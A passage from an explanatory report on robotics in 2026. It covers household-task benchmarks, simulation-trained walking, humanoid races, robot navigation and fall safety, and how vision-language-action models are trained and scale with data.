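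Holson has cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He didn't go lower because making a robot reliable takes so long. He notes that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. His second round includes a ketchup spill that the robot has to clean up completely, because commenters had complained that some robots were just waving the sponge around. He also dropped the rule against sped-up video because he had given up on getting robot companies to follow it.

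### Where the 12% figure comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual review, states in its highlights that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks". The press repeated the claim, and Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, presented it as a finding about humanoids.

The test took place entirely in simulation. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI gives the source as the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the winning team's policy completed 12.4% of its runs. "Real" presumably refers to the tasks, which came from surveys of what people want robots to do at home. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated robot as a Galaxea R1Pro, which has two arms and a jointed torso on a wheeled base instead of legs.

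The 12.4% represents 62 successes in 500 runs, with ten runs on each of 50 tasks. Each task had a time limit of twice what people needed when teleoperating the simulated robot. The contest ranked teams by a score that gives partial credit, and the winners got 0.26 on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. Neither Figure nor Physical Intelligence appears there, although the top two teams built on a model that Physical Intelligence had published. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, noted that the training data contained only successful demonstrations, so policies had no examples of recovering from a mistake.

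Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% with a score of 89.4% on RLBench, and attributes the difference to the gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. Task length is a more likely explanation, because both tests are simulations, and RLBench's tasks are short while the BEHAVIOR tasks took people more than six minutes on average. A robot that succeeded at each step 89.4% of the time would complete a 19-step task about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the tests differ in other ways, but it shows that the same level of skill could produce both scores.

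The figure is also out of date. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, including the original 50, and a tighter time limit of 1.5 times the human average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry, which completed 41.2% of 2,000 runs on the official private test. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes another system, which completed 45.4% of 1,000 runs on the public test and succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. Easier new tasks could explain part of the rise, but the 2025 winners, Larchenko and colleagues, improved their partial-credit score on the original 50 tasks from 0.26 to 0.37.

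The 2026 contest took place entirely in seven simulated houses, and the teams had 200 demonstrations of each task to learn from. So the new scores don't show that real robots can do 41% of household tasks, just as the old score didn't show that they fail at 88%.

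## Walking, running and navigating

Most legged robots now learn to walk in simulation, although simulation is an unreliable guide to how well a robot will clean a kitchen. They learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that score. Learning to walk this way involves thousands of falls, which would take months and break a real robot, but a simulated robot can restart after each one.

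### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

The policy in *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a movement controller from the chipmaker NVIDIA, receives new observations fifty times a second. Each set contains the angle and speed of every joint, how fast the trunk is turning, the direction of gravity and the joint targets that the policy last issued. That makes 93 numbers for the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. The policy gets the last ten sets, covering a fifth of a second, and no camera images. It also needs a command, such as a walking speed and direction.

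The policy then outputs 29 target angles, and the joint controllers turn these into torque using the spring-and-damper rule from the first section. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), which also uses the G1, the knee's spring constant is 150. A knee that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target therefore gets 15 newton-metres of torque, minus the damping. The simulator calculates the body's motion in steps of 0.005 seconds, and the cycle starts again.

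The reward has to express good walking as arithmetic. A simple version looks like this:

reward = a × exp(−(commanded speed − actual speed)² ÷ s²) − b × (change in joint targets)² − c × (joints past their limits)

The first term is largest when the robot moves at the commanded speed, and s sets how quickly it shrinks as the error grows. The second term discourages jerky movement and the third stops the robot from forcing its joints. Engineers choose the weights a, b and c. A fall usually ends the attempt, and with it any further reward, so the robot gets more reward by staying upright even though the formula has no term for balance. The formula has no term for gait either. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that fairly simple rewards were enough without encouraging any particular gait.

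About every half second of simulated time, the learning algorithm in *SONIC* compares the reward that followed each action with the reward predicted by a second network, the critic. It then makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely. The critic can use information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact speed of the trunk, because it is used only in training.

One simulated robot would learn slowly, so researchers run thousands of copies at once and use all their data to train a single policy. The energy-efficiency study used 1,024 copies and 369 million time steps, equivalent to about 85 days of non-stop walking by one robot. The 2021 paper had already cut training to minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) did the same for humanoids with one gaming graphics card, and the resulting policies ran on two makes of real robot.

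A policy trained in only one simulated world may depend on details that the real world doesn't share. Engineers therefore vary the physics between copies of the simulation, a technique called domain randomisation. They typically change the friction of the ground and the weight of the body, and shove the robot at random. Luo and colleagues vary the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6, shift the body's centre of mass by up to 10 centimetres, and add pushes that change the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also delays the policy's commands, and lengthens the delay during training.

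The policy isn't given the friction or the weight, so it has to learn movements that work across the whole range. If the range is wide enough, the real robot is roughly one more variation. Engineers copy the policy onto the robot, and it walks without further training.

### One policy for many movements

A robot trained with a reward for walking learns only to walk, so someone has to design a new reward for getting up or crawling. Motion tracking avoids this by rewarding the robot for copying recorded human movements. The recording provides a target pose for every instant, so the same reward works for both dancing and limping.

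Luo and colleagues started with about 700 hours of motion capture and converted it to the proportions of the G1. The most heavily weighted term in their reward scores the position of the robot's head, wrists and ankles:

2 × exp(−(average squared error in metres) ÷ 0.1²)

If all five points are 10 centimetres off, the term drops from 2 to 0.74, and at 20 centimetres it drops to 0.04. The penalty for forcing one joint past its limit is 10, which is more than the robot can get from perfect tracking in the same step.

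Training took a week on 128 graphics processors. In simulation, the largest version succeeded at 99.6% of movements of kinds that were not in its training data. Across commands from standing still to 5 metres a second, the general policy stayed upright in 197 of 200 simulated runs, compared with 86 for a controller designed specifically for walking. The difference was mostly due to the walking controller failing at running speeds.

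The policy completed 123 of 124 movements on a real G1, with one attempt at each. By the Wilson formula, that is consistent with a true success rate of about 96% to 99.9%. A movement counted as a failure if the height of the trunk, a hand or a foot differed from the recording by more than 25 centimetres. A robot could therefore drift sideways across the floor and still pass, so the test measures balance and posture more than whether the robot arrives in the right place.

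Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid-GPT*, pushed the same idea further. They sorted recordings into about 300 groups, trained an expert policy on each group, and then trained one large network to imitate all the experts. Their data came to two billion frames, though they had made it about five times larger by speeding up and slowing down the same recordings. The best version succeeded at 92.6% of unfamiliar movements in simulation. (The two teams used different tests, so this doesn't mean it is worse than *SONIC*.)

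More data helped, but with diminishing returns. Qi and colleagues' smallest network, trained on two million frames, failed at 16.7% of movements. Their largest, with a thousand times the data and 14 times the parameters, failed at 7.4%. If the trend continues, removing the last failures with data alone will take much more of it.

### Why simulation suits walking better than handling

The real-robot trials of *SONIC* also show where simulation goes wrong. The average position error of the upper body, which mostly moved through air, was almost the same in simulation (21.8 millimetres) as on the real robot (22.2). For the feet, which had to push against a floor, the error rose from 29.0 millimetres in simulation to 53.7 on the real robot.

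A simulator can model the robot's own body well because the manufacturer knows the length and weight of every part. Contact is harder to model because the forces depend on tiny details of the surfaces and change abruptly when something slips. Walking involves contact only between two known soles and the ground, and the policy can correct a poor step with the next one. A foot that lands 5 centimetres from its target on an open floor usually does no harm.

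A robot hand has to handle objects whose weight, softness and shape the engineers may not know in advance. A hand that is 5 centimetres off misses a cup or knocks it over. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, also helps less with grasping than with walking, because one way of stepping can work on many floors, while a grip that suits a brick will crush a tomato. The same simulator error can therefore leave a robot able to walk but unable to pick things up.

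### Races in Beijing

Humanoids have improved fastest at running. At the first humanoid half-marathon, held in Beijing in April 2025, six of 21 robots (20, according to Xinhua, 2026) finished, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. *70% of humanoids fail to finish world's first humanoid half-marathon* (Ngo, 2025) describes robots overheating, their batteries failing and their heads falling off. Operators guided the robots throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026).

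In April 2026 a robot called Lightning, made by the phone maker Honor, won a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while steering itself. It averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of the previous winner, and beat the human world record of 57:20. Over 100 teams entered. Before the race, Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) put the share of teams using autonomous navigation at 38%.

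A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line sooner, in 48:19. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, raising the robot's time to 57:59. Li (2026) reports that people could intervene for the autonomous robots in four kinds of situation, and Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) notes that Lightning hit a barricade near the end, fell over, and needed people to help it up.

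Sprinting has improved quickly too. *Autonomous athletes* (2026) gives the winning time for 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games as 21.50 seconds in 2025 and 8.64 in August 2026, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026), a Beijing News article on how the robots ran unaided, says they got better at staying on course partly because of a change in navigation. In 2025 most autonomous robots used cameras to follow the white lane markings and often wandered off. In 2026 they carried laser scanners and a three-dimensional map of the stadium that their teams made beforehand, so they could locate themselves to within centimetres.

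These results are strong evidence about motors, cooling and balance at speed, but only weak evidence about robots' ability to work, because a runner doesn't have to carry or open anything and follows a prepared route. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told the New York Times that a half-marathon win might impress investors but its link to productivity was "much less obvious".

*SONIC* offers a more direct comparison because it tested the same body controller that had followed 123 of 124 movements on practical tasks. Luo and colleagues connected the controller to a vision-language-action model, which chose the movements from camera images. The robot put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 trials. In the hardest task, it had to pick up a drink can, walk to a bin, hold the lid open with a foot pedal and drop the can in, and it succeeded in six of ten trials.

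### Rough ground, stairs and getting up

Ordinary workplaces are less flat than a running track. The half-marathon course had slopes, tight bends and narrow sections. CRI's *Finale des Wettbewerbs für humanoide Roboter in Beijing abgehalten* (2026) reports that full-size humanoids competed for the first time without any remote control at a national contest in Beijing in August 2026, climbing slopes and crossing rough ground within a 50-minute limit. A student competitor said that the industrial setting was very different from the laboratory and that the team's robot had to get better at handling the unexpected.

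The new motion-tracking policies don't cover stairs. A recording of someone climbing stairs makes no sense on a flat simulated floor, so Luo and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both removed such recordings. Robots can climb stairs by other means. In 2021, researchers at Oregon State University, Fern among them, trained a two-legged robot called Cassie in simulation, and it went up and down stairs without a camera. But climbing stairs is much harder for a robot that is carrying a washing machine.

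In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, Xialin He and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to stand up from its back or front, including on snow and a grassy slope. So a humanoid can recover from at least some falls if nothing breaks, though Lightning, which won the half-marathon, still needed help getting up.

### Navigation is already a business

Most commercial mobile robots don't walk. In their review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that navigation was the most mature of the three areas they studied, ahead of industrial and household tasks. The examples below are from February 2026.

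| Job | Example | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Street delivery | Wheeled robots for Uber Eats in Japan | About 7 km/h, sometimes stuck in the road |
| Delivery by air | Wing and Zipline drones in the US | Faster than ground robots, in small zones |
| Warehouse transport | Amazon's Proteus | Up to 400 kg at about 4 km/h, on one floor |
| Mining haulage | Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks | Thousands in use, with little human oversight |
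| Underwater survey | Advanced Navigation's Hydrus, $45,000 | Down to 300 m, for about two hours |
| Inspection of enclosed spaces | Flyability's Elios 3 drone, $29,000 | Boilers, mine shafts and caves, without GPS |

Legged robots are used in a few places. The delivery company Just Eat, for example, uses four-legged robots in the UK. But the best quadrupeds run for only about two hours on a charge, compared with 10 to 20 hours for wheeled robots.

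Rivière and Denain attribute navigation's lead mainly to its tolerance for small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves few contact forces, and skills learned in simulation transfer better to real robots.

Moving around is also easier to do reliably than handling objects, because a moving robot can usually correct its mistakes, while a robot that has dropped a glass can't try again. A delivery robot that has drifted to the left can steer right a moment later. It makes thousands of these corrections on a single trip, so hardly any of the small errors last long enough to matter.

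Collisions are the exception, and they are a large part of why robotaxis have spread slowly. Autonomous vehicles succeeded first in mines and under the sea, probably as much because there are few people to hit there as because the surroundings leave room for error.

The evidence on reliability is thinner than the list of deployments suggests. Nobody publishes success rates for underwater vehicles, so Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that the vehicles succeed well over 99% of the time. That is plausible, but customers might also accept a vehicle that occasionally needs rescuing if divers cost far more. Navigating buildings is also harder than the table implies. No one has demonstrated a single robot that can carry a person through a large building, opening doors and using lifts. Robots that press lift buttons take at least five times as long as people, and hardly anyone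 has tested them in buildings the robots haven't mapped.

### The danger of a fall

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks large two-legged robots are unsafe to stand near. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that a humanoid balances by putting energy into its legs, and that it quickly adds much more when it starts to fall. Anyone in the way of a leg could be badly hurt. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and he doubts that regulators will let such robots share a space with people until somebody designs a safer kind.

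Size makes the problem worse. The energy that a fall releases is

energy = mass × 9.81 × distance that the centre of mass drops

A G1 weighs about 33 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres in a fall, the fall releases roughly 200 joules, as much as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from one metre. A robot of the same shape but twice the height would weigh eight times as much and its centre of mass would drop twice as far, so its fall would release 16 times the energy.

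Wheeled machines can carry just as much energy with less danger, because they can brake and stay standing. A 400-kilogram load on a Proteus moving at 4 kilometres an hour, for example, has about 250 joules of kinetic energy. Factory safety relies heavily on a button or sensor that stops a machine by cutting its power when something goes wrong, but a balancing humanoid falls if its power is cut.

Manufacturers have several ways to reduce the danger, but none fully removes it. The company 1X made its home robot, Neo, light, at about 30 kilograms, and gave it a soft covering. In early deployments, Agility Robotics kept its warehouse humanoid, Digit, in areas closed to people. Robots can also be made to fall more gently. When *SONIC* triggers an emergency stop, the G1's joints resist movement without holding a position, so the robot sinks instead of going limp. This presumably softens the impact,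 but the 33-kilogram robot could still land on a toddler.

ISO is developing a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that stay upright only through active control. A standard can specify tests, but it can't reduce the weight of a robot that falls. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels, which would solve the balance problem on level floors.

Speed adds to the danger. At the games in Beijing, the robot sprinters outran their operators and couldn't stop quickly after the finish, so the organisers put crash mats at the end of the track. A robot at work has no reason to run at 40 kilometres an hour, and slowing it down is the simplest safety measure, though this doesn't help if it falls from standing.

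### Where locomotion still causes delay

For moving goods across a warehouse floor, hauling ore or surveying a pipeline, T(robots) has already passed, at least at the scale of thousands of machines. An AI that needs such work done can use existing vehicles. Many other jobs need a robot that can get to the right place and then use its hands, and better legs would add little there. For example, being able to run a half-marathon wouldn't help a humanoid that walks to a bin but fails to get a can into it.

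Locomotion still delays the use of robots for work done alongside people in places wheels can't reach, such as carrying a wardrobe up a staircase or plasterboard across a half-built house. A robot for these jobs needs legs that stay reliable under a shifting load, and it must not injure the person helping to carry it. Much of the difficulty lies in managing weight and making sure the robot fails safely, which faster learning in simulation won't solve by itself. The delay mostly disappears where an employer can keep people out of the area or use a robot with a wheeled base.

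## How robots are trained to handle objects

A robot can learn to walk almost entirely in simulation, but learning to handle objects usually requires recordings of real hands or grippers. Most developers use imitation learning, in which they record people doing a task and then train a network to output the person's movements from the same camera images. Training usually has three stages: pretraining on a large and varied collection of recordings, fine-tuning on a smaller set for one robot or task, and improvement by trial and error.

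### Four sources of data

Teleoperation produces the most complete recordings. An operator steers a real robot through the task while a computer logs the camera images and the position of every motor. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the package-sorting robot maker Ambi Robotics, compares this to puppeteering because the operator has to choose every motion. One robot can record at most 24 hours a day, so collecting data faster takes more robots and operators. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi collected 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. *GEN-1*, the robotics startup Generalist's account of its April 2026 model, adds that teleoperated movements are slow and less fluid because operators can't feel forces, have to cope with delays and often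 can't see well.

People can collect training data without a robot by doing ordinary tasks with hand-held grippers like a robot's while cameras record them. Xiaomi gathered more than 100,000 hours of these recordings for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. Captioning them by hand would have taken far too long, so software cut them into equal lengths and an AI model described what changed in each one, which took about two weeks. The recordings don't include the rest of the robot, and a person's arm may reach around a cupboard door in a way that the robot's arm can't. Xiaomi needed about 10,000 more hours of data, over 7,200 of them from its own robots, to adapt the model to real machines.

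Video of people using their bare hands needs even less equipment. *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate that an hour of such video costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, 100,000 hours would cost 60 to 80 million yuan, or about $10 million. Two companies each gave away that much video in the second half of 2026. The podcast episode *Ep#102* (Paxton, 2026) introduces 100,000 hours of first-person video from the data company Lightwheel. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a release of the same size, which NVIDIA took from an internal collection of a million hours.

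Video doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed or what a particular robot's wrist can do. It is also hard to recover exact movements from a flat image. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. NVIDIA's recordings avoid part of the problem because they include tracked head and hand positions. Developers still tend to need some robot data. The EgoScale project, which reported gains from human video, also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, according to EconoTimes.

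Simulation requires mostly computing time once someone has built the scenes, but contact forces are hard to model. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

| Source | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Variety, speed, and usually the feel of contact |
| Hand-held grippers | A person's time and a cheap device | The robot's own arm and joints |
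| Human video | A person's time, then processing | Forces, and the limits of the robot's body |
| Simulation | Building scenes, then computing | Accurate contact |

### Inside a vision-language-action model

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) from a vision-language model, a network already trained on internet data to answer questions about pictures. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a recent example from Physical Intelligence. The model receives up to four camera images, frames from the previous few seconds, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. It converts these inputs into tokens, which here are lists of numbers that the network can process together. A token might represent part of a word or a small patch of an image.

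The vision-language part has four billion parameters. It links related tokens, such as the word "peeler" and the image patches that show a peeler. A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, takes the results as input and outputs an action chunk of 50 steps. On most of the company's robots this is one second of movement, and the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer chunk. Training includes simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so the model learns to allow for its own computing time.

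If half the operators reached around a bottle on the left in their demonstrations and half on the right, an action expert that learned the average movement would knock the bottle over. Many developers avoid this with flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement through a few small corrections.

Call the demonstrated movement a. For a robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers, a chunk of 50 steps is a list of 700 numbers. The training program draws an equally long list of random numbers, e, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

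x = t × a + (1 − t) × e

At t = 0, x is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. As t rises, x travels in a straight line from e to a with a constant velocity of a − e. The network receives x, t and the observations o (the images, instruction and joint positions) and has to predict that velocity. The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, is

loss = average of ‖v(x, t, o) − (a − e)‖²

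Here v is the network's prediction, and the squared bars mean the sum of squared differences across all 700 numbers. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, use this loss for LingBot-VLA, a model trained on teleoperated robots. The network never receives a and e separately, so it has to estimate the demonstrated movement from the images and the half-noisy x.

To produce a new movement, the robot's computer starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and repeatedly shifts x a little way in the predicted direction. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and π0.7 both do this in five steps:

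new x = x + 0.2 × v(x, t, o)

Suppose the movement is a single joint angle, the right answer is 30 degrees and the noise happens to be −10. The velocity is 40, so each of the five steps adds 8, and x goes from −10 to −2, 6, 14, 22 and finally 30. In the bottle example, the noise determines which side the arm takes. A starting point slightly to one side leads to the path on that side, so the arm doesn't go up the middle.

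### Models that predict video and movement together

A vision-language model has learned what objects are called, but has had much less training in how they move. Some developers therefore start from a video generator, which has learned to predict how a scene will change. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting systems world-action models, which predict both the next stretch of video and the robot's next series of movements. This approach is attractive because videos of moving scenes are plentiful, while recordings that include a robot's commands are scarce.

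Wang and colleagues built a system with interchangeable parts to find out which designs work. Attaching a movement predictor to a video generator wasn't enough on its own. The model did best when the movement predictor had plenty of its own parameters and could read the predicted video, and when the program removed noise from both predictions in step. They then pretrained a model on about 6,400 hours of human video and robot recordings, which helped mainly in unfamiliar settings. Training on both kinds of recording at once worked best, because the human video added variety and the robot data supplied movements a machine could carry out.

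The two designs can also be combined. A separate image generator can supply π0.7, at least every four seconds, with new pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The VLA then only has to produce the movement that leads from the current picture to the next. This was critical when Ai and colleagues asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because the training data contained only the reverse task. Generalist's *beyond world models* instead argues against relying on existing models, and Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data.

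### From pretraining to a working skill

During pretraining, Xiaomi's model received the current scene and a caption describing how the scene would change, and learned to output gripper movements that would produce that change. People don't give instructions in that form, so the next stage taught the model to follow ordinary commands. That stage also taught it to move the bodies of real robots.

Fine-tuning on a new task can take little data. Xiaomi used an average of nine hours of data per task across four tasks, including refilling a printer with paper. Generalist reports using about one hour of robot data per task for the best results with its GEN-1 model. GEN-1's pretraining data came from devices that people wore while working, so the model had to adapt to both the robot and the task from that hour of data.

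Robots trained only by imitation can struggle to recover from mistakes, because successful demonstrations contain few examples of recovery and a policy that drifts off course soon reaches situations unlike any in its data. Reinforcement learning on the real robot, with a person or program scoring each attempt, helps it learn to recover. A real robot can't practise in thousands of copies at once, as a simulated one can, so it helps if the robot can nearly do the task already. Practice can also make a robot better than the people who taught it. For example, Generalist used reinforcement learning in training GEN-1, which can do some tasks faster than its human demonstrators.

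Ai and colleagues trained π0.7, a general model, on data that included clumsy demonstrations, failed runs, and runs by earlier models trained with reinforcement learning. People scored each run from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, and the training prompt included these labels along with the length of the run. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a time that only the fastest 15% of recorded runs beat. π0.7 roughly matched specialist models trained with reinforcement learning on a single job, such as making espresso. Removing either the labels or the robots' own runs from the training data made it worse, especially in how much it got done per hour.

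People can also teach π0.7 a longer task by talking to it. To get a sweet potato into an air fryer, a coach gave the robot one short instruction at a time. The company then trained a higher-level policy to issue the same instructions, and the robot did about as well without the coach. This training required no new recordings of the movements.

### The data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, he estimated that the largest dataset from teleoperated robots contained about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to match the amount of data used for the language models.

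Datasets have grown a lot since, although most of the growth is in recordings made without a robot.

| Collection | Hours | In years | How people recorded it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | About 20,000 | 2.3 | Teleoperation of nine types of robot | Wu and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | 11 | Hand-held grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | Wearable devices | Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* |
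| GEN-1, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | Wearable devices | Generalist |
| Human-1M, November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 | First-person video with tracking | O’Shei |

Goldberg counted data that pairs video with a robot's motor commands. By that standard, LingBot-VLA's collection is only about twice the size of the one he described. The largest collection under the looser standard has grown more than a hundredfold but would still need to be nearly 900 times larger.

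Closing the gap with human video would be expensive but conceivable. Recording a hundred thousand years of video, or about 876 million hours, would cost roughly $75 to $100 billion at 600 to 800 yuan an hour and occupy about 440,000 people full time for a year. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the datasets behind language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, NVIDIA's million hours would reach 100,000 years' worth in about five years. Robot data may grow more slowly, though, because somebody has to make each hour of it.

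Robots also may not need anything like 100,000 years of data. A VLA starts from a model that has already learned from the internet, so it doesn't have to learn what a fridge is from robot recordings. Goldberg's figure measures how far robotics is from the amount of data that worked for language, and nobody knows how much robots would need to learn to handle objects.

### What happens when the data grow

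Robots do improve with more data in a fairly regular way. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and found that the results tend to follow a power law:

error = (A ÷ D)^α

Each doubling of the training data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), where a larger α means a faster fall. For language models, an influential estimate of α is 0.076, so a doubling removes about 5% of the error. One robot experiment that Sartor and Thompson cite found values between 0.45 and 0.84 as the variety of objects and places increased, so a doubling removed 27% to 44%. They conclude that robots gain more from scale than language models do. The evidence was limited, though, because only 20 of the papers they reviewed had tested three or more amounts of data, and the errors for robots and language models measure different things.

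Generalist found that GEN-0's error in predicting the next movement, in jobs such as sorting and hanging clothes, fell as a power law with the amount of training data. A model with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six and seven billion continued to improve. Generalist concluded that robotics is no longer limited by data.

Xiaomi's experiments are easier to interpret because they measured whether real robots completed their tasks. The four tasks, which included putting shoes away, were in the training data, but the rooms and objects were new. With no pretraining on movement, the success rate was 26%. It rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours of pretraining and to 75% with 20,000. Going from 10,000 hours to 20,000 added only six percentage points. Xiaomi did not run this comparison at 100,000 hours, so its results don't show how much the other 80,000 helped.

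The last doubling cut failures from 31% to 25%, or by about a fifth. If every further doubling cut failures by the same proportion, getting them down to 1% would take about 15 more, or over 600 million hours, which happens to be close to Goldberg's estimate of the gap. This is a rough extrapolation from only two points, and a larger model also helped (the success rate rose from 75% to 79% when Xiaomi doubled the model's size). Still, pretraining data alone looks like a slow route to reliability in unfamiliar homes. Generalist reached 99% success on particular tasks by adding fine-tuning and practice.

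Wu and colleagues found that LingBot-VLA's success rate rose steadily as they increased its pretraining data from 3,000 hours to 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. But the finished model completed only about 17% of its trials across 100 varied tasks, even after 130 demonstrations of each.

### Which data to mix

Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared sources of training data in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. The baseline policy learned only from 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot. The others also learned from some extra kind of data, either before those demonstrations, alongside them, or both.

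| Extra data | Effect on unfamiliar scenes, tasks and instructions |
|---|---|
| Pictures with questions and answers | Large improvement |
| Written descriptions of the robot's movements | Improvement, larger when an AI model wrote them |
| Demonstrations by other types of robot | Improvement, mostly if used before the robot's own data |
| Human video with written descriptions | Improvement, especially with new objects |
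| Human video converted into movement codes | Helped only when robot data were scarce |
| The robot's movements converted into codes | No significant benefit |

None of the extra data made a significant difference to tasks the robot had already practised. Combining the useful kinds gave a success rate of 72.6% on new tasks in simulation, well above the baseline. The best additions all involved language and pictures, which suggests they mostly helped the robot understand what it had to do. However, after 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, the combined model was also more precise at fine work, such as capping a bottle, than a model pretrained only on robot data.

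The "new" tasks in simulation used familiar objects and surroundings, so they were a fairly easy test of transfer. Lin and colleagues didn't extract detailed finger movements from the human video, so their results provide little evidence about whether NVIDIA's tracked hands will be useful. The finding on movement codes may not hold at larger scales. Physical Intelligence uses one such code in training π0.7, and Lin and colleagues found that this code worked better when they included data from other robots.

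More data can also hurt performance if some of it is bad. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. Adding the worse demonstrations could make the robot worse if the data had no quality labels, but with labels the robot kept improving. In another test, they removed the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks, and the robot did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20%. Generalist also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the prediction errors in its comparison of eight datasets differed by less than 5%.

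### Will more data be enough?

The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering. The dispute is mostly about how long the data approach will take to work. Goldberg, who favours combining the two, accepts the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods given enough data eventually beat hand-built ones, but he doubts that the public or investors will wait that long.

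Optimists' best evidence is that useful data has become much easier to get. GEN-1 needed no teleoperation in pretraining, and data from one robot can help another. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms about as reliably as expert operators trying it for the first time, even though the company had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. If skills carry over like this, companies can collect data on cheap, light arms and use it on expensive ones. New robot designs would then add to a shared pool of data instead of splitting it up.

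However, adding more video doesn't supply forces that nobody measured. A robot might learn them from its own practice, but then developers must again pay to run real robots. Rare situations are also difficult, because a dataset can double in size and still include few examples of a jammed drawer or a torn bag.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are fully general. Engineers would use conventional methods, such as calculating an arm's path from geometry, to make a robot reliable enough for one job, then record data while it works. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data in four years. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. Ambi has since used the data to teach its robots to stack packages, a very different skill. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, just as Generalist has one in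 the claim that data no longer limits robotics.

Ambi's 22 years of sorting add up to more hours than Xiaomi's whole collection, but they would be of little use to a robot loading a dishwasher. T(control), the date when a policy can do a task reliably enough, should therefore come sooner for jobs that resemble work robots already do commercially. A narrow job may need quite little data. If a thousand such jobs each took ten hours of demonstrations, they would need 10,000 hours in total, which is what Generalist was collecting every week in late 2025. Practising and testing those jobs on real robots would probably take longer than recording them. A home robot's work is harder to divide into narrow jobs, because every kitchen is a little different and nobody can demonstrate them all.

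## What robots can and cannot handle in 2026

Some robots now handle objects for paying customers and succeed more than 99% of the time. They mostly repeat similar movements on similar objects, in places set up to suit them. Other robots, including some very advanced ones, fail most of the time at tasks a child could do.

### Warehouses and laundries

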